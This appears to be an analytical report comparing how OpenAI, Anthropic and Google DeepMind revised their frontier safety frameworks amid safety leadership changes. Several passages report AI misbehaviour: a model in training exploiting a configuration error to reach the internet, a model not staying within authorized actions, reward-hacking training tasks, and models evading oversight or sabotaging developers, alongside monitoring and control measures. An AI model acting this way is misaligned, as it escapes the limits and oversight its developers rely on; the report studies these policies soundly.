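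The existing framework, version 2, covers the Astra slowdown because it requires safeguards once a model in development reaches Critical, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI was somewhat cautious, since it acted before confirming the rating.

OpenAI had made this threshold easier to reach in 2025, which may have brought the duties into force sooner. But under both the old and new versions, a model also qualifies if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. Astra could have qualified that way, so the old text might have produced the same result.

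Other measures went further than version 2. OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

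| Measure | What version 2 already required |
|---|---|
| Pausing Astra work that lacked stronger security | Safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical |
| Pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks | No pause unless a model reaches Critical |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | No general rule of this kind, and OpenAI rates Sol only High |
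| Asking for evidence of good behavior throughout training | Tests before release, and during development if forecasts justify them |

Under the new monitoring, automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This gives managers less room to continue the activity while they argue about the evidence.

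OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The figure doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing, although The Next Web called it "a fifth of the machine". It is still a large amount for a company that needs so many chips, and it is better evidence of a change in practice than a promise would be.

The attack also exposed a gap in version 2. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, so the model behind the attack did not have that rating, and the rule about safeguards during development did not apply to it. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model either. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities, according to The Next Web. A framework that adds duties as models cross thresholds will fail in this way whenever the company underestimates a model.

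The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the critics' objection to the July merger, that a safety organization inside research can't stop research. Glaese, who now led both research and safety, defended the pauses in public. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her on the time training runs would need to meet the new requirements: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". But OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, regulators were watching, and its own framework called for action on Astra. A harder test would be an expensive pause when nobody outside was paying attention. OpenAI also hasn't said who made the August decision.

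OpenAI stopped work but did not abandon Astra. It confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Version 2 allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough.

On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do in internal tests. Version 2 of the framework has no High or Critical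 threshold for that problem, and its closest coverage is in its research categories, such as undermining safeguards.

### A promise to "evolve" the framework

News outlets reported on 18 and 19 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was less definite in its own post, where it said it would "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and release and to suit more capable models. It also called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. OpenAI did not give a date in the post or mention any clause that would change.

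The word "rewriting" seems to come from what OpenAI told reporters. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, which draws on Axios, attributes the rewrite to the company. The wording matters because OpenAI could "evolve" its approach by publishing other documents and leaving version 2 unchanged, as it has done so far.

OpenAI said its changes were not only a response to the attack, and there is some support for this, since Astra would have required new safeguards anyway. Version 2 of the framework had also left the standard for Critical safeguards to a later update, and Astra reached the Critical level before any such update. OpenAI described the safeguards in a separate post, *Path to Astra*, rather than in the framework, so someone who reads only the framework would not learn what a Critical model now needs.

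The guidelines of 29 September introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. The developer has to justify going ahead, rather than going ahead unless a test finds a problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

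The guidelines recommended removing training tasks that reward a model for cheating, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and automatically pausing a run when monitoring finds a serious problem. They applied only to reinforcement learning, not to models that OpenAI was using or selling. OpenAI added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". That framework could be the next version of the Preparedness Framework or a new document.

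OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, has a wider scope, covering research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家, OpenAI kept the safety-case process, accepting slower releases, and stopped connecting the environments where it trains frontier models to the live internet. It had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes are substantial, but the post doesn't replace the framework's thresholds or its rules on who decides.

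On 29 October, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, one of its main policy documents, around five values, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. The Model Spec is separate from the framework, so this doesn't count as a framework revision. However, Version 2 of the framework relies partly on the Model Spec to deal with persuasion, so the new text could affect that risk.

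The wait for this revision is already longer than the wait for version 2, which OpenAI published 67 days after saying that it was working on a revision. By 18 November 2026, 92 days had passed since the August promise, and version 2 had been in force for 582 days, compared with 484 for the beta. A long wait could mean that OpenAI is drafting carefully while its models change quickly. It could also mean that the company finds it convenient to keep its new practices in posts, which it can change without the SAG review that a framework amendment requires.

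### The autumn exits

David Robinson left in late September or early October. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says he had led the Safety Systems team since 2024, but Heidecke and then Jain headed safety systems in those years, so Robinson probably led a smaller group within it. He oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches. His exit is a borderline case because it is unclear which team he led and whether its main job was to reduce severe harm.

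He saw the August changes from inside OpenAI. Before he left, he wrote on social media that things there were "changing significantly by the day" but that he did not know whether the company was changing fast enough. His post supports OpenAI's claim that its practices had become stricter, and he had little reason to flatter the company.

In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, finding the problems and then fixing them. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against any one mistake. OpenAI's September guidelines draw on the same industries, so he and the company seem to agree on the model to follow but disagree about how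 far OpenAI is from it.

On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher. It told The Wall Street Journal that they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

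None of the three fired researchers led a safety team, so the list leaves out their firings, but they are relevant to the new safeguards. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and the researchers said they had warned the company about possible new designs that would make models harder to understand. If OpenAI adopted such a design, its monitoring could become less effective without any change to its written rules. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that the industry should keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

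The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to reduce independent oversight. OpenAI had promised in August to involve outside organizations in its new approach. In October it said that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. The pilot gave outsiders more access than before, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of METR's findings.

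### Why there is no gap to calculate yet

The gap between a reorganization and the next framework revision can't be measured until the revision is published, so the figure for the July reorganization is only a minimum, which statisticians call "censored". If OpenAI published no revision between Wired's report and 18 November, the gap is more than 131 days counting from that report, and more than 110 days counting from the division of preparedness work at the end of July.

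It is also unknown whether the next framework will be stricter or looser than version 2. If losing safety leaders makes it easier for a company to weaken its rules, it should be looser. OpenAI's practice became stricter in several ways in the months after Heidecke left, but the attack and Astra's rating would have put pressure on any management to act. The stricter practice therefore doesn't refute the idea, and it isn't evidence that the reorganization worked. Chen's reasons for the merger may have been sound, but the attack came so soon afterwards that nobody can tell how the new structure would have behaved without it.

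When a new version appears, whether it looks stricter or looser will depend on what readers compare it with. Suppose it requires monitoring for every model rated High, but lets managers continue a training run while they investigate an alarm. It would be stricter than version 2, which has no such monitoring rule, but looser than OpenAI's practice since August, in which staff are expected to pause unless they can rule out a breach within 30 minutes.

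## What does Anthropic show, where the policy changed often and its leadership seldom?

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times since 2023, while OpenAI has revised its framework once. Anthropic has announced only one change of Responsible Scaling Officer, the person who oversees the policy and helps decide on changes to it. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause, apparently with the same officer in the post. This is evidence against the idea that companies weaken their frameworks mainly after losing safety leaders.

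### Nine versions in less than three years

The table gives the date each version took effect, taken from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | None |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a broader judgment; adds a threshold for automated AI research; adds reports on capabilities and safeguards | Mixed |
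| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs; splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define tests one level ahead | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from a security standard | Loosening |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Ends the commitment to pause; adds roadmaps, Risk Reports and external review | Mixed |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Unclear |
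| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over external review | Tightening |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Raises the AI research threshold; shares full Risk Reports with fewer staff; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

Anthropic took 392 days to replace version 1.0 of its policy, but it published the four updates after version 3.0 within 134 days. As of 13 November 2026, it still listed version 3.4 as current.

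Anthropic's early policy sorted safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025. The promise would soon have required it to define the tests for ASL-4. Anthropic explained the change by saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. In the same version, it added thresholds above ASL-3, which partly fulfilled the promise.

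### Version 2.0 and the new officer

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced both version 2.0 of the policy and a new Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, who had held it for the previous year. The only reason Anthropic gave was that McCandlish would continue to focus on his work as chief technology officer. The company also advertised a new position, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy.

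The two events happened on the same day, so their order doesn't help show whether one caused the other. McCandlish was probably still the officer while Anthropic wrote much of the new policy, and Kaplan then had to apply it.

The officer's judgment mattered more under version 2.0. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance and approved by its board. Now staff had to write a report arguing that a model was safely below each threshold, and the chief executive and the officer decided whether the argument was good enough. A critic in the LessWrong thread *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that safeguards now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", but admitted that version 1.0 had already let Anthropic decide afterwards that a test was too conservative. Version 2.0 was also stricter in one way, because Anthropic had to treat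 a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not make the case that the model was below it.

Some of the other changes came from Anthropic's experience of falling short of its own rules. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls, all of which it considered minimal risks:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy.
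- Some tests left out standard ways of drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.
- The tests in one risk area were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale.

In version 2.0, Anthropic extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It argued that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Both arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic had just failed to meet both rules. These revisions can be explained without the change of officer.

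Anthropic left one loosening of its policy out of its long changelog. Version 1.0 had let the company relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, version 2.0 extended this to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that this would add little to the overall risk. This was a considerable change, because a rival is much more likely to have weaker safeguards than to be on the verge of causing a global catastrophe.

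### Excluding more insiders in version 2.2

Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standards, which include a security standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. The revision narrowed the range of employees this security standard had to guard against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process model weights. The standard still covers employees without such access.

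Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that could trigger the standard. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one by bypassing the safeguards than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

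Another footnote to the same policy weakens the argument about weapons. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that people could probably remove a model's safeguards easily if its weights were released. A single employee who stole and published the weights could therefore give many people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared, so the number of people able to steal the weights matters less.

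The timing also gave Anthropic a reason to prefer a narrower standard. If it needed ASL-3 security and could not provide it, the policy called for equally protective temporary measures. If those were not possible, Anthropic had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until it met the standard. Narrowing the standard made these consequences less likely. This doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, since a company can also discover that a rule is badly written when it first has to apply it.

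Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision to a footnote. The revision was short, but every substantive change in it loosened the policy. Kaplan had been the officer for 211 days by then, so the revision did not closely follow a change of officer.

### How version 3.0 ended the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed this language. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

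| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic promises not to train or deploy the model | No general promise to stop |
| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | Required at the highest AI research threshold | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Triggers a security standard and a written case that Anthropic has controlled the risk of misaligned goals | No longer a threshold |
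| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Sabotage by a widely used model | No separate category | Covered |
| Overall risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap with specific goals |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them. The loosening therefore affected its obligations for more capable future models and did not remove any existing protections.

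People disagree about how firm the old commitment was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the old commitments to pause "implied", according to Williams and Freund, but agreed that moving away from them was the biggest change. Anthropic was explicit about one level in version 2.2, where it wrote that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It had implemented that standard by February 2026, so it gave up only the general promise for higher levels, whose safeguards it had never fully defined and could lower if a rival had none.

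The change to the threshold for AI research had more immediate consequences. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the entry-level threshold, and under the old rules it would have had to treat a model as having crossed it unless it could rule that out. Fourteen days later, Anthropic removed that threshold. It had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, but it no longer had a duty to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

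#### The reasons for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. The first was that its tests were often inconclusive. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results were unlikely to do so.

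Its second reason was that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had become more interested in growth and competitiveness. Its third was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited the research organization RAND, which had described the highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". This example somewhat overstates what the old policy required. Version 2.2 required at least protection against theft by state-level attackers, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's lower SL4 standard, although Anthropic had warned that more might be needed.

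Anthropic removed the commitment before it had faced the choice the commitment was meant to govern. It acknowledged that the situation in its argument, falling behind less careful rivals, "has not yet arisen".

Karnofsky also argued, in Williams and Freund's summary, that if crossing a threshold forces a company to adopt expensive safeguards or stop work, the company has a reason to deny that its model has crossed it, which makes its public statements about risk less reliable. The argument is a good one for reducing what companies lose by disclosing risks. It would also apply to many other rules that depend on a company's own tests, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the testing.

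#### What reviewers made of it

Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 rather negatively at first but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not provide adequate safeguards: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly and offer more transparency instead. They preferred the third. Losing the promise seemed less significant to them because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

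They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would copy the loosening without the added transparency. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying its most capable models. They also objected that Anthropic sets the goals in its roadmap and judges its own progress.

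An early update to the roadmap illustrates the problem. By 2 April 2026, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had completed two goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report. Launching a project is much easier than getting results from it, although Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, was more worried about what the revision implied. He said in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode with its safety plans" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. The article's full headline also links the change to threats from the US Department of Defense. Anthropic did not give these threats as a reason. They came at about the same time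 as the revision, but that doesn't show they influenced it.

### What is left of the pause, and the updates after version 3.0

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. First, if it has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, it must match their overall level of safety before going ahead. Neither promise applies if even one such competitor can't make that argument and Anthropic has no clear lead. Version 3.1 added a reminder that Anthropic can still choose to pause in other cases.

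Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model with the same "highly capable" label and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost complete report and can publish criticisms. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review in other cases. The requirement therefore depends partly on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has changed twice since February.

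Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without AI's help. For the second criterion, version 3.4 also requires the rate to be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

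For example, suppose AI systems improved ninefold each year before they contributed much to research. Without their help, progress would now slow to threefold a year, but with their help it stays at ninefold. Two years at the slower rate would also produce a ninefold improvement, so AI has doubled the rate of progress by Anthropic's definition. This could have been enough under version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year, which equals two years of improvement at the original ninefold rate.

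Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect when AI dramatically accelerates its own improvement, and that AI which merely prevents a slowdown might not do this. The aim is coherent, but the change loosens the policy because it makes the threshold harder to reach and so postpones the outside review and the promises to delay.

Version 3.4 also narrowed the group that must see the complete Risk Reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some details and the company's growth. In the same version, it promised to tell the public whenever it had removed something from a report, and it allowed each report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used the full 30 days for its next report, published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July.

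It is hard to judge whether version 3.3 made the policy stricter or looser. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help a team cause far more damage than COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19, which is stricter. But it also requires the model to be able to replace a rare, world-leading specialist, which is looser because a model could give significant help without being able to do that.

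### Was turnover really low?

Turnover was low in the most important safety post, Responsible Scaling Officer. Two people, McCandlish and Kaplan, are known to have held it since 2023, while OpenAI has had three heads of preparedness and went about ten months without one. Neither left Anthropic when the post changed hands. Both are co-founders with another senior job, which probably makes them less likely to leave than a hired head of safety. Their seniority also makes the officer part of the company's top management, so a long tenure is not evidence of independence from management.

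Kaplan appears to have held the post since October 2024. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a successor, but version 3.4 describes the officer's duties without naming anyone. The lack of an announcement doesn't prove that Kaplan still holds the post, since OpenAI changed the chair of its Safety Advisory Group and didn't tell the public for two months.

Other safety staff did come and go.

| Date | Change | On the main list? |
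|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | Jan Leike announces that he has joined to lead an alignment team | Yes |
| 15 October 2024 | Kaplan succeeds McCandlish | Yes |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins the technical staff | No, because he held no post that meets the seniority test |
| February 2025 | John Schulman leaves, about six months after arriving from OpenAI | No, for the same reason |
| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, resigns | Yes |
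| 2026 | Tino Cuéllar leaves the Long-Term Benefit Trust to join the company | Borderline |

Leike had resigned from OpenAI less than two weeks earlier and said he wanted to continue the Superalignment team's mission at Anthropic. Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026.

Sharma's exit matters most here because it came 15 days before version 3.0. In a public resignation letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people and organizations to act on their values, and that he wanted to do different work, including writing. His complaint about values could apply to the coming revision, but he did not mention the RSP.

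Sharma's departure is unlikely to have made version 3.0 possible. Anthropic published the new policy with a roadmap and its first Risk Report, and the rules required the board to approve the policy after consulting the Trust. The company could hardly have started and finished all of that in the 15 days between his departure and publication. Sharma may have seen a draft before he resigned, and it could have contributed to his decision to leave, but his letter doesn't establish that.

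Cuéllar's move is harder to classify because a trustee is not a safety officer. It still matters, since the Trust is meant to be independent of the company. He had been a trustee since January 2026, according to Anthropic, so he had joined the Trust only weeks before the company had to consult it on version 3.0.

### Does a large loosening require a change of leadership?

Version 3.0 appears to be a counterexample to the claim that companies weaken their frameworks only after a safety leader leaves. Kaplan had apparently been the officer for 497 days when it took effect. Under the policy's rules, he and the chief executive had to propose the change, so he seems to have helped propose the loosening. Keeping a safety leader in place is therefore not enough to protect a framework, at least when that leader agrees that the rules should change.

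Version 3.0 loosened the stopping rule even though it also improved reporting, because a report on a dangerous model doesn't require Anthropic to stop building it. Kaplan may well have accepted the loss of one promise in exchange for the better reporting. Version 2.2 made a much smaller change, but it loosened the policy without tightening any of it. Together, the two revisions make it difficult to argue that loosening a policy requires a new officer.

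Departures among other staff are a more serious problem for the argument. Some safety researchers who would have opposed version 3.0 may have left while Anthropic was writing it, and outsiders can't rule this out because the company doesn't publish a list of who they are. But almost any growing company loses some researchers in the months before a revision. If every departure counts, the claim that turnover precedes revisions will nearly always be true and explain very little. The claim is useful only if someone can identify a person whose departure changed the text.

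Arrivals may have affected Anthropic's policy more than departures. Karnofsky joined Anthropic after version 2.0 and led the development of version 3.0 about a year later. The list of leadership changes omits him because he did not hold a senior safety post, yet he may have influenced the policy more than anyone on it except Kaplan. A newcomer with a different view of what a framework should promise could change it without anyone leaving. Version 3.0 is therefore good evidence that a company can loosen its rules without replacing the officer, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would have loosened them if the people drafting them had stayed the same.

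Anthropic's experience also doesn't rule out that departures made a difference at OpenAI. OpenAI's heads of preparedness could only advise, so losing one may have left the chief executive with less opposition to a change he already wanted. At Anthropic, the officer and the chief executive seem to have wanted the same change, so the officer's departure would not have reduced opposition to it.

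## How did Google DeepMind's safety organization change between versions of its framework?

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times since May 2024. Over the same period, Google mostly moved or combined its safety teams, and few of their leaders resigned publicly. The version dates below come from Google DeepMind's list, which still showed version 3.1 as the latest on 29 July 2026.

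| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges its Brain team with DeepMind | General reorganization |
| 21 February 2024 | Press reports a new AI Safety and Alignment organization under Anca Dragan | Appointment |
| April 2024 | Google consolidates more AI teams, apparently including Responsible AI | Borderline merger |
| 17 May 2024 | Version 1.0 | First publication |
| 4 February 2025 | Version 2.0 | Revision |
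| 11 June 2025 | Koray Kavukcuoglu becomes Google's chief AI architect | General executive change |
| 22 September 2025 | Version 3.0 | Revision |
| 17 April 2026 | Version 3.1 | Revision |
| 5 August 2026 | Demis Hassabis hands daily control of the lab to Kavukcuoglu | General executive change |
| August 2026 | AI Responsibility team reportedly leaves the lab | Unconfirmed |

### From the merger to the first framework

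Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014 and merged it with Brain, one of its own research teams, in April 2023. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as an attempt to keep up in the AI race. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the work needed "greater speed" and a simpler way of making decisions. The introduction to Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind*, which recaps what Google's chief executive and the lab's head told staff, also promised safer development. The merger was a general reorganization, so it is not on the main list of safety leadership changes, but the later safety teams worked inside a lab that Google had set up to move faster.

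The first clear safety change came ten months later. TechCrunch's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024) reported that Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at Berkeley, would lead a new organization called AI Safety and Alignment. It would work on AGI safety and on safeguards for Gemini models, where the near-term concerns included bad medical advice, child safety and bias. Dragan said she wanted models to understand human values better, "to know what they don't know", and to resist attacks. She planned to split her time between the lab and Berkeley. The organization also covered less severe harms, but long-term safety was central enough to its work that this report counts her appointment as a safety leadership change.

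In April 2024, Pichai's *Building for our AI future* announced a further consolidation of AI teams to speed up progress. Google's Responsible AI teams seem to have moved from its research division into Google DeepMind then. This is a borderline case of a change to the safety organization, because such teams also work on fairness and other everyday harms.

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced version 1.0 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May, 86 days after Dragan's appointment was reported and between 17 and 46 days after the April consolidation.

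### What each version changed

| Subject | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biology only: helping amateurs with known threats, or experts with new ones | Adds chemical, radiological and nuclear; one threshold, for helping actors with few resources | One threshold, for help that adds harm "at severe scale" | Adds a lower, "tracked" level |
| Cyberattacks | Automating attacks on weak targets; helping amateurs with severe attacks | Making attacks on weak targets far cheaper; cutting the cost of severe attacks to a tenth | One threshold, for help that adds harm at severe scale | Unchanged |
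| AI research | Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress; full automation | Substantially faster AI progress, "e.g. 2x"; full automation | Substantially faster progress, with no figure; automating the work of any Google team that improves AI | Unchanged |
| Misalignment | Future work | Two exploratory levels | Two levels, "illustrative only" | One tracked level, with duties |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | One exploratory threshold | Unchanged |
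| Security | Five tiers, not matched to thresholds | RAND level 2, 3 or 4 for each misuse threshold | Level 2, 3 or 4 | Level 2 becomes "2+" |
| Other developers | No condition | Google's adoption "may depend" on theirs | Their models affect decisions about each Google model | Unchanged |

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models every time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It described several tiers of security and deployment safeguards but planned to match them to thresholds later. It hoped to have the whole framework working by early 2025. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the framework with the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

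Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) filled the gap in security by recommending a level from RAND's security scale for each misuse threshold, with the highest levels for models that speed up or automate AI research. It also tightened the deployment rules by requiring the company to have an approved safety case before making any model above a misuse threshold generally available. Version 1.0 had reserved safety cases for its higher tiers of deployment safeguards.

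Other changes in the same version loosened the framework. Google DeepMind replaced the testing timetable with a plan to test "regularly". It dropped the threshold for helping experts develop new biological threats, apparently without giving a reason. It also removed a threshold for models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves, explaining that the new section on deceptive alignment (here, an AI system deliberately undermining human control) covered most of that risk.

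#### The promise to stop

The wording on stopping work became weaker with each of the first two revisions. Version 1.0 committed Google DeepMind to pausing deployment or development, or to taking extra steps such as more precise tests, if a model came close to a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Under version 2.0, the response "may involve" a pause, and version 3.0 doesn't mention one.

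Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) keeps some of the old duty, though less visibly. The company can't release a model above a threshold until a governance body accepts the safety case. Further development is acceptable only if the model's security is adequate, so poor security could still require a pause. This may be why METR, in December 2025, counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development. But the company decides what is adequate, and one way to qualify is to match the security others give similar models.

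#### Conditions that depend on other developers

Version 2.0 introduced the broadest condition, which was that Google DeepMind's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that this version came out a week before an AI summit in Paris. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defended the general idea by calling security a collective-action problem, in which one company's protection is worth much less if the others don't provide it.

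The argument is strongest for theft, because securing Google's model achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable one from a rival with weaker security. It is weaker for misalignment, because monitoring a model inside Google reduces the danger from that model whatever other companies do.

Version 3.0 gave rivals a larger role in decisions about individual models, although the company also removed the sentence, which looks like a tightening. If a Google model crosses the cyber threshold while a rival already offers a similar model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind can judge that its own release adds little risk. Version 2.0 allowed this kind of comparison only for security levels. Unlike OpenAI under its rival-release clause, Google DeepMind doesn't have to announce that it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards.

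#### Manipulation and misalignment

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. The company called the threshold exploratory, and it recommended only level 2 security because it expected manipulation to cause harm slowly enough for society to develop defenses.

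The change in how the framework treats misalignment is harder to classify. Version 2.0 set two levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control. The company considered automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning "an effective mitigation" at this level. At the second, monitoring no longer works. Version 3.0 kept both levels but called monitoring "one possible mitigation" and gave no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

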